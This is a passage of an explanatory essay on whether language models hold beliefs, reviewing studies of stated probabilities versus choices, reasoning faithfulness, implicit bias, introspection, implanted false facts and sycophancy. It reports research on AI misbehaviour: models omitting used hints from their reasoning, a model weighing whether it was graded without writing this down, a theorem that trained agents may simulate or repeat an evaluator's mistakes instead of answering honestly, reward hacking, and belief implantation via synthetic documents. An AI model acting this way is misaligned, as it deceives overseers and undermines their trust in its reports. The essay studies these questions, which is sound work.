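The log has to record whole propositions, because a system representing "don't kill humans" uses the same concepts as one representing "kill humans". It also has to record the system's attitude to each proposition, because believing that banks often refuse loans to a certain group is very different from having that as a goal.

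The methods that Chalmers reviewed in January 2025 did only part of this. A probe like the one for Othello can find only propositions that researchers thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of simpler features, don't require researchers to choose what to look for in advance. One applied to Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, of which about 100 were active at a time. When researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. But most of these features correspond to concepts, and a list of active concepts doesn't show how they are combined. Feng and colleagues (2024) made some progress on this problem by detecting when a model links a name to a country, as in "Greg lives in Italy". Models that reason in writing produce whole sentences, but these can leave out important steps or give false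 reasons for an answer.

Chalmers expected the project to take decades. Researchers would also need to check each entry in a log, because it might list a plausible thought that played no part in what the model did. They could do this as in the Othello experiment, by changing the activations that the entry describes and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

Even a perfect translation of a model's current activations would miss most of its standing beliefs. While Mara asks about tax, walnuts might never appear in a log of her instance's thoughts, but that wouldn't show that the instance had lost the information. To find out, someone would have to ask it about her allergies or ask it to suggest a cake for her.

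## Do a language model's statements predict its choices?

Mara's assistant might say that she is allergic to walnuts and then put walnuts in her cake. If models often did this, their statements would predict their choices poorly. An interpretationist, who attributes whatever beliefs best make sense of behaviour, would then have little reason to attribute beliefs to them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested how consistent models' answers were by asking them many different questions about the same unknown fact.

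### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases from each of three domains. Each medical case was a patient's profile from a US health survey, and the model had to judge whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The Werewolf cases came from a game in which most players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The model read a transcript from the point of view of an innocent player and had to judge whether another player was a werewolf. The last 500 cases were social-science experiments, and the model had to judge which of two conditions had the higher average result.

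For each case, the researchers collected 16 outputs, each from a separate prompt. In three of the prompts, they asked how likely something was, once as a number between 0 and 1, once as a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and once as a choice from five probability ranges. In the other 13, they asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease.

They then supposed that a single hidden number between 0 and 1, *z*, lay behind all 16 outputs for a case, and interpreted it as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision, they fitted this formula:

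> logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*)

Here *a* = 1 means the model takes the action, for example by recommending screening. The logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which is 0 when *p* is 0.5 and rises as *p* does. The number α reflects how readily the model acts, and β reflects how sharply its choices change as *z* rises. The model's decision threshold is the value of *z* at which it is as likely to act as not, which occurs when logit(*z*) = −α ÷ β.

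Smolin and Wilder required β to be positive, because screening makes more sense when the patient is more likely to be ill. If β were 0, *z* would make no difference to the choice. If it were negative, the model would recommend screening less often as it became more confident that the patient was ill, and it would be hard to call *z* a belief about illness. Restrictions like this make the test informative, because a flexible enough formula could encode any behaviour in one number.

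### When is a bet worth taking?

Twelve of the 13 decisions came with instructions about when to act. In four of them, the model could accept a bet that gained *r* points if, say, the patient had kidney disease and lost 1 point otherwise. Someone who thinks the probability of disease is *p* expects to gain *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × 1 on average. This is positive only if

> *p* > 1 ÷ (*r* + 1)

Suppose a model reports a probability of 25%. At *r* = 4 the threshold is 20%, so the model should accept, for an expected gain of 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 = 0.25 points. At *r* = 2 the threshold is 33.3%, so it should refuse, because accepting would lose 0.25 points on average. Smolin and Wilder also used *r* = 9 and *r* = 19, which give thresholds of 10% and 5%.

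The remaining eight decisions used the same four thresholds in different words. In one version, the model was instructed to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In another, the prompt described missing a sick patient as four times as bad as screening a healthy one. A model that chooses only by the average result should choose the same way in all three versions. Stating the payoffs also helps with the problem of the two umbrella carriers, whose desires the observer didn't know, but only if the model adopts those payoffs as its own.

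The formula allows a model to be erratic. Suppose that *z* is 0.25 and the model's thresholds are exactly right. If β is 1, the model will accept the good bet at *r* = 4 only 57% of the time and the bad bet at *r* = 2 40% of the time. If β is 10, the figures are 95% and 2%. The degree of belief is the same for both values of β, but an observer could infer it from a few choices only when β is 10.

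### How well does the number predict?

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to some of the cases and tested it on new ones. They estimated *z* from the three reports of likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. One of their scores, the concordance index, measures how often the prediction correctly orders pairs of cases in which the model gave different answers. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

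The nine models tested ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. The most capable scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. They were more likely to act as *z* rose, but the relationship was weak and noisy, while strong models nearly always acted when *z* passed a threshold. Neither a second hidden number nor a more flexible curve improved the predictions. For the strongest models, a formula fitted to two domains and two of the three wordings could also predict choices in the third domain with the third wording.

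In the best models, a single stated probability captured over 90% of the predictive performance above chance that the full set of answers achieved. For instance, if the full set gave a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, the stated probability alone would give at least 0.86. In weak models it captured considerably less.

Weaker models also showed framing effects, meaning their thresholds depended on the wording. They often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described the action as a bet. Such a model might put the chance of disease at 60% but refuse a bet that is worth taking at any probability above 33.3%. Smolin and Wilder argue that it can still have a degree of belief, because its answers all rise and fall together, but that it may not hold this belief as a probability. The framing effects were largely absent in the strongest model they examined.

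The results are good evidence that the stated probabilities of strong models predict their decisions in tasks like these. But the prompts told the model to reason before each answer, which made agreement easier. A model deciding on a bet could write "about 25%", work out the threshold for betting and follow it. Its choice would then follow from a statement it had just made, whereas Ryle's skater can be cautious without telling himself anything. The scores also measure consistency, not accuracy, so a model that judged every patient by age alone could do very well. The researchers also dropped any case in which a model failed to give all 16 answers in the required format, which left only 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

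Smolin and Wilder point out that they studied only one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions, a small part of what people use language models for. They also accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that *z* is a belief. They warn against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence as people do.

### The same model, different reasoning

It is also unclear whether *z* belongs to the model or to an instance of it. Smolin and Wilder tested this on Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in a domain, each model wrote five separate passages of reasoning about how likely the unknown fact was, without having to settle on a number. The researchers then continued each passage five times, asking for a probability each time. This gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 probabilities per model in each domain.

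Two probabilities that followed the same passage of reasoning were typically more alike than two that followed different passages, which suggests that the reasoning made a difference. Sharing a passage typically explained about half of the variance in the answers to a case. Answers that followed the same passage also generally predicted one another better, though answers that followed different passages still had some predictive value.

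So instances of a model tend to start with similar opinions and diverge as they reason. This supports attributing the rough opinion to the model and the more exact one to the instance. The proportion may differ in the strongest models, which did not include these two.

The experiment also shows how a model's statements and choices can fail to match even when each instance is consistent. Suppose one instance reasons its way to a probability of 15% and another to 30%. The second accepts a bet at *r* = 4 that the first would have refused. A researcher who compared the first instance's statement with the second's choice would mistakenly conclude that the model bets against its beliefs. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly reports that probabilities from different conversations frequently broke the rules of probability, but that stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation.

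### Studies that found a mismatch

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus and measured how confident each model was in its answers. Then they showed each model the market's odds, gave it an imaginary $100, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. The models bet on the side their own confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more often than not.

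Each model mostly chose the same sides when the researchers changed how much it was supposed to value money, so the bets were not random. Most of the models could also use odds correctly. When the market gave a fair coin only a 25% chance of landing heads, every model except Gemma 2 9B consistently bet on heads, the underpriced side.

In another of their experiments, models answered trivia questions, such as which drink Pope Clement VIII recognised as Christian in 1592, and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. They tended to search more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate, and for some models it was close to zero. The researchers also told models that their answers were wrong. A consistent model would more readily give up answers it was less confident in, but the models showed this tendency only moderately.

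How consistent a model seemed depended on how Pal and colleagues measured its confidence. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, the average was 0.36 when they asked the model to state its confidence as a number, 0.47 when they used the probability it assigned to an answer, and 0.61 when they sampled its answer repeatedly and counted how often it gave the same one. They find it plausible that these methods fail to measure whatever guides the model's actions, and also that some models have no fixed confidence to measure.

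*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that requires no assumption about the model's preferences. Suppose a model states that each of 100 patients has a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses the disease in only some of them. If the 30% reflects all its information about each patient's risk, the patients it diagnoses should be ill no more often than the rest. If they are ill more often, its choices contain information that its statements left out.

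The researchers gave 200 cases from each of four medical tasks to Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5, one set to reason at length and one to reason very little. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's choices contained information about who was ill beyond what its stated probabilities gave, though usually not much. Someone predicting who was ill from the stated probability would reduce their error by an average of about 5% if they also knew the choice made by DeepSeek R1 or the longer-reasoning GPT-5, and by 15% if they knew Llama's. Some of this could be due to rounding, since a model might state "30%" both for a patient whose risk it estimates at 27% and for one it estimates at 33%.

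Yamin and colleagues also checked whether models moved towards a diagnosis as their stated probability of it rose. The models clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. The results were compatible with this pattern but less clear in six others, and went against it in one, Llama's diagnoses of children with fever.

These mismatches are between separate conversations, but *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports one within a single response. Gemma 2 27B had to choose repeatedly between buttons with unknown average rewards. The researchers asked it to use a standard rule that scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus, which is larger for buttons tried less often. The model wrote out the rule, did the calculation and then chose a button. It correctly calculated which button the rule recommended 87% of the time. In those cases, it chose that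 button only 21% of the time and the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time.

The model is like Ryle's pupil, who accepts the premises and recites the rule but doesn't draw the conclusion. The problem seems to be mostly that it explores too little, since the same model came close to the best possible play when the researchers made sure it tried every button at the start. Schmied and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train smaller Gemma models on the models' own reasoning, which made the models explore more. The researchers expect their findings to hold for larger models but did not test any.

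### Updating is a different question

Other researchers have asked whether models revise their probabilities as Bayes' theorem requires when they receive evidence. Suppose a patient has a 25% chance of being ill, which is odds of 1 to 3, and then tests positive. If a positive result is three times as likely in someone who is ill as in someone who is healthy, the odds become 3 to 3, and the probability should rise to 50%.

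Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models depart from this standard. Some ways of getting a model to take in evidence produced nearly perfect updates, while with others the model seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong to begin with, so reasoning perfectly from it doesn't help.

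Smolin and Wilder cite this work among the reasons some people doubt that models are coherent, but it doesn't compare statements with choices. A model could raise its estimate from 25% to only 35% after the positive test, which is a mistake, and then bet as someone who believed 35% should. Yamin and colleagues found that models whose choices fit their statements well did not necessarily do well at following the rule that an overall probability must equal the weighted average of the probabilities for each subgroup. For example, if a patient is equally likely to be a smoker or not, and the chance of disease is 40% for smokers and 10% for others, the overall chance must be 25%.

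### Is it the model, the task or the measure?

| Study | Models | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder | Nine, up to GPT-5.6 Terra | Reports of likelihood and one-off decisions | Close match in strong models, loose in weak ones |
| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout | Stated probabilities and diagnoses | Small mismatch, larger for Llama |
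| Pal and colleagues | Seven, up to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Confidence and bets, searches or replies to users | Bets matched at most 79% of the time |
| Schmied and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B | A calculation and the choice that followed it | Choice usually departed from the calculation |

The strength of the models explains part of the disagreement, but not all of it. Smolin and Wilder found a clear trend across nine models using the same prompts, and the studies with the worst results used older or smaller models. But in Pal and colleagues' experiments, the average correlation between consistency and performance on the task was only 0.51, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. Calibration, which means being right about 70% of the time when one is 70% confident, correlated even less with consistency, at 0.17 on average.

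The task matters too. With the same four models, learning the choice reduced the error by an average of 16% for heart disease but only 2% for fever. One-off decisions also leave out much of the difficulty of acting. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models can update their beliefs almost as Bayes' theorem requires, but get worse at it as an interaction goes on.

Whether the same behaviour counts as a success or a failure can depend on the measure. Suppose a model gives four patients probabilities of 10%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and accepts the bet at *r* = 2 only for the last. A researcher who compares each choice with the best choice given the model's own probabilities will count two mismatches out of four, because the model refused two bets that were worth taking. Smolin and Wilder's main test would count no mismatches, because the model accepted the bet where its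 probability was highest and the formula can set its threshold at 70%, which fits all four choices.

Their approach is a better test of whether a stable degree of belief lies behind the choices, while the stricter comparison is a better test of whether a user can rely on what the model will do. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) illustrates the difference. Models' stated confidence was informative, but they kept answering questions when wrong answers carried heavy penalties and declining would have been better. They may have lacked the right beliefs about their chances, or they may have given the penalties little weight.

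However, a lenient measure doesn't explain everything. Pal and colleagues scored searches and replies to users by whether they rose or fell with confidence, with no set threshold, and still found only moderate agreement. The best-supported explanation is that stronger models are more consistent in one-off decisions with clearly stated payoffs. Finding out how far this extends would require running the newer models on Pal and colleagues' tasks.

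### Can training make a model report its beliefs?

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a large class of training methods can't guarantee honest answers, so rewarding models for honesty may not remove any remaining mismatch. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is what the agent considers most likely. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report and repeats it is honest but not truthful.

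Suppose developers train a model to say whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer checks its answers. All the code in training is simple enough for the engineer to judge without error. Two policies would then earn full marks: saying whether the code is correct, and saying what the engineer would think. They differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, and none of that was in the training. The theorem generalises this example:

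1. The evaluator rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess.
2. These guesses are always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation.
3. The training method has no preference between agents that perform optimally in training.
4. The method may therefore produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

A companion theorem shows that if an evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, then every agent that performs optimally under all conditions will be dishonest, because repeating the mistakes earns more reward than correcting them.

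The proofs assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, that questions refer to these variables unambiguously, and that the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes. They also concern plain answers such as "the code is correct", not stated probabilities like those in Smolin and Wilder's experiments. The main theorem shows only that a dishonest agent is possible, not that it is likely. It doesn't apply to a method that favours honest agents. Friedl and colleagues suggest looking for such a method that bases its feedback on a model's internal states as well as its behaviour.

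Comparing statements with choices would expose only some dishonest models. If a model called faulty code correct but declined to run it, Yamin and colleagues' test could detect the extra information in its choice. But the test requires the researchers to know which code is faulty, and in the hardest cases they don't. Smolin and Wilder's main method doesn't require the true answers, so it could still reveal a model whose choices conflict with its statements. It could not identify a model whose statements and choices both follow the engineer's opinion.

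## Do language models show the differences between deliberation and habit?

Smolin and Wilder told their models to reason before each answer, but a model can also answer immediately. The immediate answer might be compared to habit, and the reasoned answer to deliberation. If that comparison is right, models should show the same differences that people show in control, self-awareness and response to evidence.

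### Is written reasoning deliberation?

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, and reach the right answer, 5 cents, only by working it out. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) models the first thought as a language model's immediate reply and the working out as a long series of written steps. Reasoning can also make both people and models worse at the same kind of task. People can learn to recognise strings of letters that follow hidden rules, but they do worse if they have to put their reasoning into words. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which models also did worse on such tasks when they reasoned first.

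One brain produces both a person's habits and their plans, so a language model could also have both, even though the same weights produce every token of its reasoning and its answer. A bigger problem is that speed is a poor guide to whether a process is deliberate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) mentions Keren and Schul's point that a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. A model that writes out a memorised proof takes a long time without deliberating, while Claude had "rabbit" ready as a rhyme before it began the line.

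To run the devaluation test on a model, someone could train it to use a tool that earns a reward, tell it that the reward is now worthless, and see whether it still uses the tool. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so for now calling a model's immediate answers habits is only an analogy. Even a model that stopped using the tool might not be planning in full. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that an agent could pass the test by storing predictions of which situations follow each action and combining them with the new values.

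### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

A model's written reasoning is unlikely to be deliberation if the model would have given the same answer without it. In 2025 Anthropic added hints to questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. For more worrying hints, such as those that implied unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% and 19% respectively.

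When a model's written reasoning leaves out a hint, the rest of that reasoning may still have contributed to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava argued in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) that the hint test confuses incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning, since a short text can't describe everything that a network computes. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other tests. People's explanations have similar faults. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments from 1977 in which people confidently gave the wrong reasons for their choices.

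A more direct test is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that the small model Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly in several steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. On school arithmetic, the model followed the altered step to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time. It usually reached the right answer without pointing out the mistake. On a set of harder reasoning problems, it went wrong 40.9% of the time. Jia and Mu altered numbers in the arithmetic and words in the harder problems, but this difference doesn't explain the gap, because the model went wrong 64.5% of the time when they altered numbers in difficult arithmetic.

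The answer therefore seems to depend on the written reasoning mainly when the model needs it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other studies that suggest the same, and one in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. Stronger models can presumably do more without writing anything down, so fewer questions will be hard enough for the text to matter. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned about whether someone was grading it, and did not always write this down. Reasoned answers to hard questions are the best candidates for deliberation in a model, because on easy questions the model may already have its answer before it writes any reasoning.

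### Control over associations

When asked directly, GPT-4 seemed almost free of prejudice. If a question didn't give enough information to answer, it correctly said so 98% of the time instead of relying on a stereotype. Bai, Wang and colleagues then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a version of the Implicit Association Test that doesn't depend on speed (*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, 2024; journal version 2025). The model has to write one of two labels after each word in a shuffled list.

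In one reply, GPT-4 wrote "boy" after five of seven sciences and "girl" after five of seven arts and humanities subjects. This reply's bias score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43, where 0 means no bias and 1 means that every word follows the stereotype. In another reply, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black". On average, the models showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested.

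Bai and colleagues also asked for decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a White and a Black job candidate and recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. It was more likely to recommend the White candidate for the executive post. Biases in decisions were weaker than biases in associations, but they also appeared for 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

The pattern resembles that of Juliet, whose grading doesn't match her egalitarian opinions, but it is less clear that an automatic process is responsible. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) gave people a similar word test about speakers of a Dutch street language. Participants scored 0.84 on average and seemed to be sorting the words into categories deliberately. A model might likewise treat the list as a puzzle about which words usually go together.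 This explanation fits the hiring task less well, though that task also forces the model to give each candidate a different job.

If reasoning gives models more control, their scores should fall when they reason first. Apsel and Jones tested this in February 2026 with 15 of the stereotypes, running each test 50 times:

| Model | Answering at once | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, compared with o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
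| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The first row compares two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference. The result for Claude is better evidence, because the researchers tested the same model with reasoning on and off.

Apsel and Jones then used words that people rate as neutral but that usually appear alongside positive or negative words. "Restore", for example, tends to appear with "peace" and "health", and "cause" with "damage" and "illness". Reasoning did not reduce these associations in any of the models. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning lets some models apply their training not to express social prejudice. That would explain both results, but the companies' training methods are mostly secret.

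There is less evidence about instructions. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes asking ChatGPT that question after the word test. ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its own associations, but this doesn't show that it would do better on the next list.

Newer tests give mixed results. In *ImplicitBBQ* (April 2026), all eight open-weight models showed more bias when a text only hinted at a person's social group than when it named the group, while three closed models were about equally biased in both cases. Llama 3.3 70B scored as more biased than some much smaller models. *Guilt by Association* (October 2026) asked nine models to guess a person's gender after a sentence that mentioned something associated with women. Even when the person in the sentence had little to do with that thing, "female" answers rose from 14% to 35%.

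Models also have partial control over their activations, as people often do over their own associations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The pattern for "aquariums" in their activations was then stronger than usual. When Lindsey told the models *not* to think about aquariums, the pattern was weaker, but still stronger than when aquariums weren't mentioned at all.

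### Reporting what is going on inside

Language models have read countless descriptions of people's thoughts, so they can write convincing ones whether or not they have any access to their own states. To tell the difference, Lindsey changed the states and checked whether the reports changed too. The experiment worked roughly as follows:

1. Record a model's activations after a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for other words. What remains is a pattern that represents bread.
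2. Tell the model that someone may inject a thought into its activations.
3. Add the pattern for one of 50 concepts, or nothing, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought.

With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. It had to report the injection before writing the word for the concept, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own output. The injections also did not make it say yes to unrelated questions.

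However, most trials failed. When Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model once denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." It was responding to something it couldn't report, like people whose behavior shows an attitude they sincerely deny.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (March 2026) also found the ability to detect injected thoughts in open-weight models, but only after they had been trained to act as assistants. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. At a fairly weak setting, the assistant version detected 10.8% of injections, with no false alarms. Removing the part of its activations that leads it to refuse requests raised the detection rate to 63.8% and the false alarm rate to 7.3%. Models learn to deny having thoughts, and this may mask an ability to report on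 their states.

It is less clear what the models are detecting. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026) accepts that they detect injections, but asks whether they represent their own states or only react to something irregular. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (August 2026) cites evidence that models notice an intervention much more reliably than they identify it. A person who can only say that something feels odd has much less self-knowledge than one who can say what they are thinking.

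Tests without injections have been less favourable. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song (2025) asked 21 open models questions such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and measured the probability each model assigned to the sentence. If a model had special access to itself, its answers should have predicted its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, but there was no evidence that they did. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports a similar failure with temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. A different model that read the same text could judge the temperature just as well.

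Models may also know about their lasting tendencies. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to behave in particular ways could sometimes describe that behaviour. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls this ability unreliable unless developers train it specifically. The ability may have a simple explanation. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites evidence that narrow training can work like adding one fixed pattern to a model's activations, which would push its behaviour and its self-description in the same direction. The effect weakens when the behaviour appears only after a trigger, much as a person may struggle to recall a bad habit away from the place that sets it off.

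*Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026) reports that what models say about themselves is mostly generic. Training improved their predictions of their own behaviour, but it also changed that behaviour, so one model partly described how it used to behave. Gertler similarly worried that people may change a belief by considering it.

A model can still report its beliefs about the world. If asked whether it believes that Paris is in France, it can use the transparency method and consider where Paris is. Special access would matter for states that this method misses, such as biased associations. People can predict their own scores on association tests fairly well, but nobody appears to have asked a model to predict its scores before taking the tests.

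### Facts implanted by training

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, one at a time. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They compared three methods: writing a persuasive prompt, editing the weights directly, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true.

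To test whether a claim had spread, the researchers set tasks that depended on it without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintenance. Claims introduced through prompts or documents usually affected the results, while those introduced by direct editing had little effect. The researchers then challenged the model by telling it that it had just learned something false, or by having another model argue against the claim for four turns. The model often dropped claims from prompts but kept most of those from documents. In a separate test with Qwen3 32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning made almost no difference.

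A probe trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained partly on implanted claims, could still identify most of the false ones, missing only the most plausible, which were about recent events. The stricter probe's success doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieved those claims, because the invented documents differed from ordinary text in other ways. For example, they contained more expressions of surprise.

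Models held claims that contradicted basic knowledge much less securely. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This mix of responses looks like in-between believing.

Slocum and colleagues treat surviving a challenge as a sign of belief, whereas Helton thinks a belief must be open to revision. These ideas are compatible, since a person who had read thousands of documents recommending 450°F would have some reason to hold out against one critic. It is harder to say whether training on documents is more like learning from evidence or like drilling a habit. Training on varied documents made a claim spread further than training on rewordings of a single text did, so repetition alone doesn't explain the result. But varied documents also link the claim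 to more topics, which could strengthen mere associations.

Two papers found further limits. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026) trained a model to accept whatever facts its prompt supplied. This worked better than prompting alone, but the model still abandoned these beliefs in longer arguments. *Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026) studied reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Models that learn to do this sometimes start to misbehave in other ways. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. A claim can therefore shape what a model says and how it does related tasks without having every effect one might expect.

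### Changing an answer

A model can stick to a claim stored in its weights through four turns of argument, but models often abandon an ordinary answer as soon as someone disagrees. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for each of 2,000 cities. They then gave it advice from an imaginary second model with a stated accuracy and asked for a final answer. They could also hide the model's first answer from it, which is impossible with people.

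The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. It wasn't just copying the visible answer, because when the researchers gave it an obviously wrong answer to an easy question and presented that answer as its own, the model usually changed it. Seeing its earlier choice apparently made the model more confident, although that choice wasn't new evidence.

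Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' theorem, the model's confidence should fall to 0.8 × 0.3 ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, its confidence fell by an average of 2.58 times as much as it should have. In this example, a fall that large would leave the model at about 37%, so it would change its answer. When advice agreed with Gemma, its confidence changed by nearly the right amount. GPT-4o also showed both biases.

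Changing one's mind after a challenge can be a good thing, of course. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, published in November, told models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before answering again. These are the results for Qwen3 4B:

| Longest reply | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 points |
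| 1,024 tokens | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 points |

With the longer reply, the challenge raised accuracy because the model had many wrong answers to correct. If *c* is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and *k* is the share of right answers it abandons, a challenge raises accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy is below *c* ÷ (*c* + *k*). Here *c* was 0.432 and *k* was 0.136, so the threshold was 76%, and the model started at 66%.

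Lee also trained a probe on activations from just after the challenge, before the model had replied, to predict whether the model would change an initially wrong answer. When replies were short, the same probe helped to predict whether the model would abandon a *right* answer, possibly because both changes reflected a general readiness to switch. With full replies, the probe did not improve on predictions from the model's confidence alone. This is some of the best evidence that reasoning makes a model's response more selective, though Lee tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions.

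Making a model less likely to change its answers is a poor substitute for reasoning. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found that methods that stop models from giving in without a reason often make them worse at responding to good reasons. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggests that this happens because the two behaviours depend on some of the same internal components.

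Gregg's correction changed what people said about two groups but not their automatic responses to them. Nobody appears to have tested whether a correction can change a model's stated opinions without changing its word associations.
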